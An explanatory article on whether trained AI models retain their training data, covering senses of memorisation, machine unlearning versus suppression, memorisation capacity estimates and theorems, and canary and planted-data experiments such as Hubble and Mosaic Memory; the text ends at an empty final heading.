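# Whether trained AI models keep their training data, and what can show that it has been erased

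## What it means for a model to keep or lose its training data

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, and training sets those numbers from data. After training, people sometimes want some of that data removed. European data protection law gives individuals a right to demand that companies delete their personal data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than a hundred pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of infringing copyright. Safety researchers would like to remove hazardous knowledge from models. Research on removing things from trained models is called machine unlearning, and it depends on what a model still holds of the text, images or records it was trained on. People who disagree about this often mean different things by "hold".

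### How training changes a model

Most current models are neural networks. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes these as layers of connected nodes, where each connection has a strength. These strengths are called weights or parameters, and training consists of adjusting them.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "once upon a", a model trained on fairy tales will probably give "time" the highest probability. A separate procedure picks a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

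Suppose the training data contains the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned right", which completes an example from OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. Early in training, the model might give "right" a probability of 0.01. The loss measures how bad that prediction was. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7, and a probability of 1 gives zero.

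A gradient step lowers the loss a little. For each weight, the training software works out how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, then moves the weight a short distance the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

If the old weight is 0.500, the slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.480. The software updates all the weights at once, usually using a batch of many passages, and then moves on to the next batch.

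This procedure doesn't link the weight to the file that the sentence came from, so if someone deletes the dataset the next day, the weight is still 0.480. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells people who ask about their personal data that its models have no access to the original training data after training. This lack of access is also why deleting the data doesn't change the model.

Reversing the one step later doesn't work either. The software computed every subsequent step from weights that this sentence had already changed, so the sentence affected all of those steps too. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly find and delete one training example in a model's parameters the way one deletes a database entry.

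### Four senses of "retain"

The weakest thing one can mean by "the model retains this item" is that the item had an influence: a model trained with it differs from a model trained without it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out a way of measuring this that comes from the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. For a training example with input *x* and label *y*, the score is

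Pr[model outputs *y* for *x*, when trained with the example] − Pr[model outputs *y* for *x*, when trained without it]

The formula uses probabilities because training involves chance (the random starting weights, the order of the data), so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. Their example is a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model can fit this odd example during training, but no model trained without it would call that cat a chair, so the score is high. For a correctly labelled cat among thousands of others, the score is close to zero, because the model learns the same thing from the other photographs. Feldman calls this a memorisation score, and *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, also classes it as memorisation. "Influence" is the safer word, because the score compares two training procedures and doesn't show what anyone could extract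 from either model. The score also covers only an example's effect on the prediction for that same example. Triantafillou and colleagues measure its effect on predictions about other examples separately, as cross-influence.

An influence may or may not be large enough to detect, and even a detectable one may not let anyone extract the text. Suppose a model gives a certain medical letter a slightly lower loss than it gives to comparable letters from outside the training data. A tester might conclude that the letter was probably in the training set, yet be unable to get a single sentence of it out of the model. A statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data is called a membership test. *Memory Dial* (2026) also distinguishes membership tests, which concern whether individual examples leave a detectable signal, from extraction, which concerns whether specific sequences can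 be recovered. Detection alone can do harm. If the whole dataset consists of patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a person's letter was in it also learns that person's diagnosis.

A stronger claim is that the weights encode the item's content. Memorisation in this strict sense means that the model holds information about a particular training item beyond what general knowledge of such data would supply. A high probability for "time" after "once upon a" is not evidence that the model has memorised any particular fairy tale. By contrast, a model with only general knowledge would give a random ten-digit phone number a probability of one in ten billion, which corresponds to about 33 bits of information. If a model gives that number a probability of one half after its owner's name, and the prompt did not supply the extra information, about 32 of those bits came from the weights. *How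 much do language models memorize?* (2025) takes this general approach and measures memorisation as the number of bits that a model holds about a dataset. Lemley and Cooper describe the same condition as a sharply peaked distribution, like a die that lands on 3 in 95% of rolls. They add that even the people who build models typically can't tell which pieces of data a model has kept, or where in the weights they are.

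The strongest sense is that someone can reproduce the content by prompting the model, word for word or nearly so. This is extraction. A successful extraction is evidence of memorisation only if the words came from the weights; a model that repeats a paragraph from its own prompt has shown nothing. And the inference doesn't run backwards. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, point out that a model can encode a sequence that no prompt reliably brings out, and that a failed extraction is therefore no evidence that the sequence was absent from training. (Researchers can also compute the probability of a passage directly, without waiting for the model to produce it.)

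Researchers define "memorised" in different ways. Cooper and Grimmelmann use it only when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of an item can be reconstructed from the model, by prompting or any other means. A model that held only a few bits of information about a document would not meet their definition, but it would have memorised a small amount under the wider definition used here.

Whether a model retains its training data by default depends on what "retain" means. If it means that the data influences the model, the answer is broadly yes, because training changes the weights in response to data, although the influence of any one item may be negligible. A model does not retain its training data in the sense of being able to reproduce every item as text. For definitions between these two, the answer depends on the item. Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that all large generative models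 memorise some portion of their training data, while Lemley and Cooper warn against generalising across all the training data of even a single model.

OpenAI writes that its models "do not store or retain copies" of their training data, and that training adjusts the parameters slightly to reflect patterns. This is right about the format, since the weights don't contain a folder of documents. But some documents may still be recoverable from the weights because, as Cooper and Grimmelmann observe, a sufficiently detailed pattern can describe a particular text perfectly.

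### Four salaries

The differences are easier to see in a much smaller "model", such as an average. Four people earn 30, 40, 50 and 80 thousand a year. Their employer publishes the average, 50 thousand, and shreds the list of salaries.

The 80 has influence, because without it the average would be 120 / 3 = 40 instead of 50. But nobody can work out the 80 from the published average alone. Salaries of 10, 50, 60 and 80 also average 50, and so do four salaries of 50. The fact that different data can give the same result later becomes a problem for anyone who wants to prove an erasure to an outsider.

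A colleague who knows the other three salaries, and that there were four people, can work out the missing salary from the published average. Four times 50 is 200, the three known salaries add up to 120, and so the missing one is 80. Shredding doesn't prevent this calculation. Whether the average "contains" the 80 depends on what other information the person looking at it has. The same is true of models, where the other information might be the opening lines of a document, a large part of the training set, or a second model trained on similar data.

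The salary of the person who earns 50, by contrast, was used in the calculation but had no effect on the average. Without it, the average of the remaining three is 150 / 3, which is still 50. The colleague who knows the other three salaries could still work out this one from the average, but only by also knowing that there were four people, which the average doesn't show.

The analogy is limited because an average is a single number, whereas a large model contains billions of numbers and so has far more room for details of individual items.

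### Erasure, and things that resemble it

If the person who earns 80 asks the employer to erase that salary from the published figure, the natural response is to publish 40, the figure that would have resulted if the 80 had never been on the list. Similarly, the usual standard for complete erasure from a model is a new model trained from scratch on everything except the item in question.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state the standard formally. Let *D* be the training data and *F* the forget set, meaning the data to remove. The retain set is *D* without *F*. Because training is random, retraining on the retain set gives a probability distribution over possible models. Unlearning is exact if the procedure yields the same distribution as retraining. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions, measured on either the weights or the model's behaviour, stays below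 a chosen tolerance.

A common version of the approximate definition has two parameters, ε and δ. For any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in that set must be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ. The same must hold with the two procedures swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, any outcome is at most about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than the other.

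Under this standard, a model may still produce an item after the item has been erased. If the reference model gets the item right because it learned the same thing from the remaining data, a correctly unlearned model should get it right too. Triantafillou and colleagues note that erasing an item that had little influence requires no change to the model, just as erasing the 50 would leave the average unchanged. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number, which a model retrained without it might still generate from what it has learned about phone numbers in general.

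Making a model know nothing about a topic is a larger goal than removing a specified set of data, because it calls for a model trained without any data on that topic. Researchers have not agreed on names for these two goals, and two recent proposals conflict. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for removing a specified set of data. Triantafillou and colleagues would call that "untraining" and use "unlearning" for removing the whole concept.

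Retraining is an imperfect standard for comparison. It is often too expensive for the largest models, and somebody still has to decide what belongs in the forget set. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a developer removing Spiderman should drop only the copyrighted images or also photographs of people in Halloween costumes. They put "gold standard" in quotation marks for such reasons. Still, it is hard to see what else "as if the data had never been there" could mean, and without a reference model, a low score on questions about the forgotten material is nearly impossible to interpret.

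Suppression stops a model from outputting information that remains in its weights. Developers can suppress information by training the model to refuse certain questions, lowering the probability of certain strings, or teaching the model a substitute answer. Yoon and colleagues note that many benchmarks count a model as having forgotten when its answers no longer overlap with the correct ones. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score on such a test. The reference model might well score lower, since it could give a partly correct answer from general knowledge, so the benchmark rewards the refusing model for behaving differently from the reference model.

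Their other example concerns skills. A developer trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and must later remove them. The developer can easily block the original questions, but if the solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, that improvement is also part of the solutions' influence. Erasure then requires removing the improvement, unless the reference model would have it anyway.

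Unlearning can also hide information inside a model without removing it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers by steering the models' internal features and checking whether the supposedly deleted categories came back. For most methods, they largely did. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) offers a theoretical reason this can happen in language models: the decoder turns internal representations into words, but the rest of the network determines what those representations contain. Changing the decoder can therefore suppress an answer while leaving the representations intact.

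An output filter is even further from erasure. It is separate software that checks a model's answers before the user gets them, and it does not change the weights. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to be able to recognise Spiderman, so the overall system may need to keep the information that its developer wants to withhold from users.

### What is outside the weights

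A chatbot is a model inside a larger system, and that system stores data outside the model. It has logs of past conversations. It may also have a retrieval database, from which software fetches documents to add to the prompt, and a chat memory, which stores notes about a user for later sessions. All of these hold ordinary records, which an operator can delete.

Company promises about deletion mostly concern these stores. OpenAI deletes cleared chats from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal obligations and chats that it has already separated from the user's account. Anthropic promises in *Updates to our consumer terms* that it will not use deleted conversations in future model training, which leaves open what happens to models already trained on them. The stores also complicate testing, because a chatbot that recites a document may have just retrieved it from one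 of them, in which case the recitation is not evidence about what the weights contain.

The weights are the hard case, and they raise two questions. The first is what a model keeps of its training data, in each sense from mere influence to word-for-word reproduction, when nobody has designed it to forget. The second is what observation, if any, would show that a particular item is gone, rather than still present but undetected by the test that was run.

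## What theory says a model must keep and cannot keep

A model's weights have a finite size, which limits how much of the training data they can hold. A model that predicts rare cases accurately must also hold some minimum amount of information about them. Researchers have estimated the maximum by experiment and proved minimums for simplified tasks.

### Measuring memory by compression

Prediction and compression are closely linked. If a model gives a text probability *p*, a standard method called arithmetic coding can write that text in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a text that the model predicts well gets a short code. *How much do language models memorize?* uses this to define memorisation without relying on generated text, which its authors don't regard as proof that a model has memorised anything. The memorised bits of a text are

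code length using a reference model − code length using the reference model and the trained model together

The reference model represents general knowledge of that kind of data. In the second term, the coder uses whichever of the two models gives the text the higher probability. If encoding a paragraph takes 200 bits with the reference model and 140 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 60 bits of it.

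The subtraction removes general knowledge, which does not count as memorisation in the strict sense. In one of the paper's examples, a training text contains a question about the value of 2¹⁰⁰ and the 31-digit answer. A model that can do arithmetic would predict those digits without having seen them. The researchers call what remains after the subtraction "unintended memorisation".

The weak point is the reference model, because nobody knows the true distribution of English text. For real text, the researchers had to use another trained model as a stand-in, and a different stand-in would give different numbers. Random strings avoid this problem because their distribution is known. The researchers drew strings of 64 tokens, picking each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704. The strings have no general pattern to learn, so a model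 that can encode one in fewer than 704 bits must have memorized some of that particular string.

They then trained models on larger and larger sets of strings. The models memorised small sets completely, but beyond a certain size, adding more strings did not increase the total number of bits memorised. Models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a million parameters could therefore hold about 5,000 of the strings.

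Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra space went unused. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters and got 3.95 bits. Their result increased with longer training. It was 3.04 bits after 16,000 steps and was still rising slowly at 256,000. Strings from outside the training set showed almost no memorised bits, as expected.

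### From small models to large ones

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. *How much do language models memorize?* mentions a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes (presumably a compressed size, since it is under four bits per token). The weights could hold about 0.05% of that, or roughly one bit for every 500 tokens if spread evenly.

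This extrapolates far beyond the capacity experiments, whose largest models had 20 million parameters, 400 times fewer than 8 billion. The researchers also trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but to check a prediction about membership tests. Still, the conclusion barely depends on the exact figure. At 16 bits per parameter, the whole weights file is 16 gigabytes, about 0.2% of the size of the data, and no training method can make it store more than 16 gigabytes of information.

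A tiny fraction of a huge dataset can still be a lot of text. By the same estimate, a model with 70 billion parameters can hold 31.5 gigabytes. A 100,000-word novel takes up about 600 kilobytes as plain text, so more than 50,000 would fit uncompressed. Most of the space has to go to other things, such as grammar, reasoning and common facts, but even if those took 99% of it, more than 500 novels would still fit. The limit applies to the total, not to any particular book, so it can't be used to rebut a claim that a model has memorised one. It also doesn't limit how many items influenced the model.

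*How much do language models memorize?* found that, on real web text, memorisation of individual sequences fell as the training set grew. Performance on new text got worse as the amount of data approached the model's capacity, then improved once the data exceeded it. One explanation is that a model without room to store each sequence separately has to store what the sequences have in common.

### Why the estimates differ

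Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. They trained models on invented biographies, with birth dates, universities and employers, and used each model's accuracy to calculate how many bits it must have stored. Their main experiments varied the wording of each biography, so the estimate covers facts rather than exact text. The models had to see each fact about 1,000 times during training to reach 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

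What a model keeps depends on the rest of the training data as well as on the item itself. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for rare useful facts, those seen 100 times, fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful text, much like a website's domain name, reduced the drop to a factor of two.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, got a lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter. They trained models with roughly 5,500 to 21,000 parameters to give random labels to random inputs. They used strong weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Both discourage memorisation. They also counted only one label for each four-token input, whereas the experiments with random strings counted every token. Song and Ye present the figure as what their models achieved under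 these conditions, not as a ceiling for the architecture.

In the larger experiments of *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (October 2026), networks stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter when all parameters are counted, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues looked for the smallest network that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, and found that the number of facts grew exponentially with the network's width. This seems to contradict a fixed number of bits per parameter, but each person or place in the facts had its own row in a lookup table, so the table grew with the dataset. In the largest experiment, the table had about 316,000 weights and the rest of the network had 4,617.

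*On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves that a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, needs only about √*N* parameters to memorise the labels of *N* sufficiently distinct inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. This reduces the number of parameters needed but not the number of bits, so it does not get round the limit. A million random yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so storing them in a thousand parameters would take about a thousand bits of precision per parameter. Real models use 32 or fewer.

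Recognising a fact takes less memory than reproducing it. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) studies how much memory a system needs to tell true facts from a much larger number of plausible false ones. A system that accepts every true fact and wrongly accepts a fraction ε of the false ones needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. At a 1% error rate that is 6.6 bits, while reproducing a random ten-digit phone number takes 33. The paper also proves that, under the usual training loss, the best use of limited memory is to be confident about all the true facts and some false ones. The setting is idealised, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's confidence in a statement as evidence that the statement was in its training data.

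### Why accurate models must fit rare examples

Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that, for some kinds of data, a model is less accurate if it learns general rules but ignores the peculiarities of single examples.

Suppose a model learns from 50,000 photographs to sort animals into groups such as birds, insects and mammals. One photograph shows a hummingbird hawk-moth, an insect that hovers in front of flowers and looks very like a hummingbird. From the other 49,999 photographs alone, the model would call it a bird. Learning the label "insect" for this one picture is worthwhile if about one in 50,000 future photographs will show such a moth, but it gains almost nothing if only one in a billion will.

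The learner can't tell which of these is true, because it would have seen one moth in either case. Feldman's argument depends on this uncertainty. In many real datasets, a large share of the data belongs to categories about as rare as one in 50,000, so a learner that ignores every one-off example loses many that matter. Fitting the useless ones as well does almost no harm. The best policy is therefore to fit them all, including some wrong labels that nothing else in the data contradicts.

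The proof assumes that the data is a mixture of many small categories and that the learner doesn't know in advance how common each one is. It also assumes that the learner can't work out the labels of many rare categories from the rest of the data, and that fitting one example helps with others of its kind. Then:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong

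Here τ is the expected frequency of a category, given that it appeared exactly once in the training data. Feldman calculates τ for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common category is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. With 50,000 categories and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are the only one of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. Getting them all wrong would add about 8 percentage points of error. With ten equally common labels, guessing would be right a tenth of the time, so the added error would be about 7 points. This is large compared with the best possible learner's error of about 15%.

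In this argument, the model must memorise only the label. It has to store something like "pictures similar to this one are insects", which is far less information than the picture contains. Feldman measures this memorisation with the influence score from the previous section.

Experiments support the theory. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later identified memorised examples in standard image datasets and found that models trained without them were significantly less accurate. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first test of the theory on language tasks, and a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts it as further confirmation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model combine rare features.

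### Why some tasks force a model to store irrelevant details

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proves that for some tasks, a model must store irrelevant details of its training data to reach near-optimal accuracy. For example, a learner with a hundred photographs of a kind of moth could see that a flowerpot in one of them is irrelevant, but if it had only that photograph, it couldn't tell. In one of the paper's tasks, each example is a long row of bits, a few of them fixed by its category and the rest random. A learner with a single example from a category can't tell which bits are fixed. To reach that accuracy, it must store an amount of information proportional to the size of the whole example, most of it about the random bits.

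The other task is closer to language. Each category has its own random string of bits. Each training example gives a category's number and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point and with some bits flipped. In the test, the model gets another beginning from the same category and must predict the next bit.

In the proof, Alice has the training data and may send Bob one message, which stands for the trained model. Bob has only the message and the test question. The question could be about any position in the string, and Alice doesn't know which when she writes the message. Bob has to guess whatever she leaves out, so she needs to send nearly everything she has. Since she has only one copy of the string, she can't tell the typing errors from the correct bits, so she sends the errors too.

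For a version with one category and no typing errors, the bound is

information in the message ≥ ((*d* + 1)/2) × (1 − *h*(2ε))

where *d* is the length of the string and ε is how far Bob's error rate exceeds the best possible. The function *h* measures uncertainty in bits and is zero when its input is zero. With a string of 1,000 bits, Alice has about 500 bits on average. If Bob's error rate is within one percentage point of the best possible, her message must contain about 430 bits of information about them.

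The theorems hold for every learning algorithm and every kind of model, so a better training method wouldn't help, but more data would. The theorems depend on many categories appearing exactly once in the data. If there are as many examples as categories, and the categories are equally common, about 37% of the examples are the only one in their category. With twice as many examples the share falls to about 14%, and with enough examples it reaches zero and the argument no longer applies. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) shows how the memorisation that a task requires shrinks as examples accumulate.

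The theorems also don't show that anyone could recover the stored details. Brown and colleagues tested this separately by training small classifiers on artificial data. An attacker who could only query the classifier recovered, on average, more than 97% of the bits of the one-off examples. Real text is much messier, so this result shows that recovery is possible, but not how often it happens.

### How far the theorems apply to language models

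Language models predict the next token, much as in the string task, and their training data is full of things that appear once. But the theorems describe learners that come close to the best accuracy their data allows. A large language model probably can't do that for the rarest material, because its training data may be thousands of times larger than its capacity. In that case, the upper limit determines how much the model can memorise. Feldman's inequality still holds, but the model makes more errors instead of memorising the rare examples.

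Ordinary training also puts rare items at a disadvantage. Guo and Li argue that language and reasoning take precedence over random facts in the memory they share, because they lower the loss on much more text. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments are consistent with this, since facts the model saw fewer times took up less of its capacity. A real model therefore probably stores less about items that appear only once than a near-optimal learner would.

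Another difficulty is that Brown and colleagues assume the categories are independent, whereas in written language they are related. A biography of an obscure chemist, for example, has a lot in common with biographies of other chemists. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is a significant simplification, though they expect weaker results to hold without it. According to the 2025 survey on the long tail, it is unclear how well such results carry over to more typical datasets. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) adds that the need to memorise depends on the definition used, and that a suitable randomised compression of the trained model can sometimes remove that need.

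The exact bounds therefore don't apply to language models, but a model probably still has to store a detail that nothing else predicts, such as a phone number, in order to complete it reliably.

### Which items a model is likely to keep

According to theory, a large language model cannot keep all of its training data, because its weights are far too small. An accurate model must still keep more than general patterns, at least when much of the data consists of rare cases that no general pattern covers.

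A model is most likely to keep in its weights items that occur many times in the training data and are hard to predict from the rest of it, such as a poem copied on thousands of websites. Storing the poem takes up space only once but lowers the loss at every occurrence. The model is least likely to keep an individual ordinary item, such as one weather report among thousands, because memorising it would hardly lower the loss.

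Theory doesn't settle whether a model keeps an unusual item that occurs only once in its training data. A near-optimal learner with enough room would keep such items. A model with too little room has to lose most of them, and the theorems don't predict which. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity. Across 93 models with published weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, larger models answered more questions correctly. Li's explanation is that each model keeps only facts above a rough popularity cutoff. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name the field and one genuine work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations. The pattern may look neater than it is, because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

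A model's limited capacity protects the privacy of most one-off records. But Brown and colleagues point out that when a model does have room, the records most useful for it to memorise are unique ones from small groups, which are also the most likely to be sensitive. Training methods that limit the effect of any single record, such as differential privacy, tend to lose the most accuracy on those same groups.

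## Experiments that plant known data in training

If the theory is right, a model should keep items that are frequent and hard to predict, and lose most of the rest. This is hard to check on a finished model. If the model completes a training sentence word for word, the sentence may have appeared hundreds of times in the data, or it may be easy to predict. Often both are true, because much of the text that people copy, such as slogans and legal boilerplate, is also predictable.

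Researchers who control the training data can test whether a model does well on a text because it trained on it or because the text is predictable. They prepare a set of texts, toss a coin for each to decide whether to add it to the training data, and keep the rest as matched controls. Because the choice does not depend on how predictable a text is, the two groups differ on average only in whether the model trained on them. If the model then does better on the planted texts than on the controls, by more than chance would explain, training on them caused the difference. Random planting also lets researchers measure the average influence of a whole group of items with a single model, without training another that leaves them out.

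### Canaries

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted random strings, which they called canaries, in training data. In one experiment, they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. They then compared the probability the model assigned to this sentence with those it assigned to the same sentence with every other nine-digit number. The planted number was the most probable of the billion possibilities. The second most probable number differed from it by one digit and had about a fifteenth of its probability.

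They turned such rankings into a measure called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted canary)

With a billion possible numbers, the one ranked first has the maximum exposure of about 30 bits, and the one ranked 1,000th has about 20. A number that was not in the training data will typically rank near the middle, for an exposure of about 1 bit. The ranking is necessary because a raw probability is weak evidence of whether a text was in the training data. Any decent model of English assigns a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", regardless of which one it was trained on.

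A canary can have the maximum exposure even if the model never produces it. In the experiment above, the model's most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, although the planted number began with 2. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses canaries and exposure, but measures exposure separately from what the model generates, because probabilities can show slight memorisation even when the model's answers show none.

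The number of copies needed varied widely. Four copies were enough for a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs to memorise a canary fully. Carlini and colleagues also tested Google's Smart Compose, which suggests ways to finish a sentence in an email, by training it on a billion sequences. A canary planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which puts it in the top thousandth of the possibilities, and the rarest canaries left no measurable trace. They attribute this to the large amount of training data, because the model was trained on each canary fewer times than a model that goes through a small dataset repeatedly.

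*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured how much of their training text language models reproduce word for word. The amount grew with the size of the model, the number of copies in the training data and the length of the prompt. Each relationship was log-linear, so every doubling added roughly the same amount. A test that uses a short prompt can therefore miss text that a longer one would bring out. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in three newer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Putting another document in front of the prompt mostly changed borderline cases, though it made a few previously unextractable passages extractable.

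Both studies used text that was already in circulation, so they can't fully rule out that the most repeated text was also the easiest.

### The Hubble models

Random planting in large models takes a lot of computing, because every condition needs its own training run. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used about 200,000 hours of processor time for *Hubble*. Their eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (1 or 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training text (100 or 500 billion tokens) and two versions of that text (with and without planted items).

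The planted items imitate data that people worry about. They include passages from popular and obscure books, passages from Wikipedia articles too recent to be in the rest of the training data, invented biographies, court records, chat logs and questions from standard AI tests. The researchers randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for the smaller sets. They also removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the planted items, so that items assigned 0 copies would not appear at all. Counting repeats, the planted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. The models trained on it did as well on general tests as those trained without it.

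The control failed for one set of items, a language test called ELLie. Many of its questions share their first sentence, and the random draw put some of these in the "0 copies" group and others in the groups with copies. Models trained without planted text got almost none of the questions right, but models trained with it got more than half of the "0 copies" questions right because they had seen very similar ones. Wei and colleagues concluded that this test was no use for studying dilution.

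### Dilution and size

Both corpora contain the same planted items, repeated the same number of times. But on nearly every test, the 8-billion-parameter model retained less of them when it trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion. Retention therefore depends on the amount of other text as well as the number of copies. Wei and colleagues call this effect dilution. It could occur because each item makes up a smaller share of the larger corpus, or because the model trains on about five times as much other text between copies and so has more opportunity to forget.

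Larger models memorised more of the planted data. On the 500-billion-token corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more strongly than the 1-billion-parameter model at the same number of copies, and its memorisation became measurable with fewer copies. Among three models with about the same number of parameters, the one with the most layers memorised slightly more than the others.

A single copy can have a measurable effect on average. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, accuracy on three sets of test questions rose after one exposure. Because this is an average over many questions, it doesn't show which ones the model had seen. For book passages planted once, a membership test on the largest model did barely better than guessing.

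### Different tests, different verdicts

Wei and colleagues tested for exact reproduction by giving a model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checking whether it produced the next 100. They also measured the loss on each passage. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus had a significantly lower loss on Wikipedia passages with four copies in its training data than on passages it had never seen. Its rate of exact reproduction was not significantly different at four copies, and only started to differ at 16.

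Exact reproduction is a demanding test because a single wrong token means failure. If the model's first choice is correct 95% of the time, independently at each token, it will get 100 tokens in a row right only 0.6% of the time. At 99%, it will succeed 37% of the time. A model can therefore learn a lot about a passage before it reproduces any of it exactly. The two measures give opposite results on whether the model memorised the Wikipedia passages at four copies, and Wei and colleagues warn that this affects debates about copyright.

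Each invented biography contained a long random identifier. Given only the person's name, the models continued with a generic statement. Given the preceding part of the biography, they could produce the identifier, and they could also pick it from a list of candidates. The researchers describe their results as lower bounds on memorisation, because a different question can bring out information that the first one missed.

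The chat logs gave a similar result. When a model had to choose which of ten personal descriptions matched a username, it did about as well as guessing. The researchers then gave the description and asked for the username. For chats with 64 copies, the best model chose correctly from ten options 34% of the time. A tester who asked only the first question would have concluded that the model hadn't connected the usernames with the descriptions.

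### Why removing exact copies is not enough

Since repetition has such a large effect, removing duplicates before training is an obvious precaution. Many developers do this, often by deleting any run of 50 or more tokens that appears elsewhere in the data. But this method can miss passages that repeat with small changes.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, planted 100 artificial sequences, each 100 tokens long, in 100 public-domain books and trained an existing model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books. Each sequence appeared ten times. They then used a membership test to tell the planted sequences from similar ones they had left out. They scored the test by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random planted sequence above a random unplanted one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

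| How the sequence appeared | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten versions, 4 of 100 tokens changed | 0.87 |
| Ten versions, 32 of 100 tokens changed | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

Most of the effect of repetition survived when the researchers changed four tokens. If the model had treated each version as a separate text, the ten versions would have had no more effect than the single copy. When the researchers spread the changes evenly, no two versions shared a run of tokens long enough for the usual filters to catch.

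Near-copies are also common in real data. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the duplicated sequences in The Pile, a widely used training dataset, also had at least one near-copy with no more than four tokens changed. Studies that count only exact copies may therefore attribute to them some memorisation that comes from near-copies. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026) reports that the group later found near-copies with 10% of their content changed had 60 to 80% of the effect of exact ones. In real datasets, sequences with 1,000 exact copies had more than 20,000 near-copies.

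Facts can survive even greater changes in wording. Wei and colleagues trained further models on biographies paraphrased differently each time. When the prompt included the rest of the biography, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the right detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% when the copies were identical. When the prompt gave only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on identical copies, provided the biography appeared many times. Removing a fact from a model therefore requires finding every document that states it, however it is worded.

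Repetition affects image models too. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) describes an image generator trained on a dataset with 64 images repeated between 2 and 800 times. The study gives each image a score that rises when training has made the image a stable end point of the generating process. The median score was 0.137 for images outside the training set, 0.142 for images that appeared once, and between 1.04 and 1.43 for those repeated eight or more times. About a third of the images the model generated were copies of repeated images.

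### Forgetting during ordinary training

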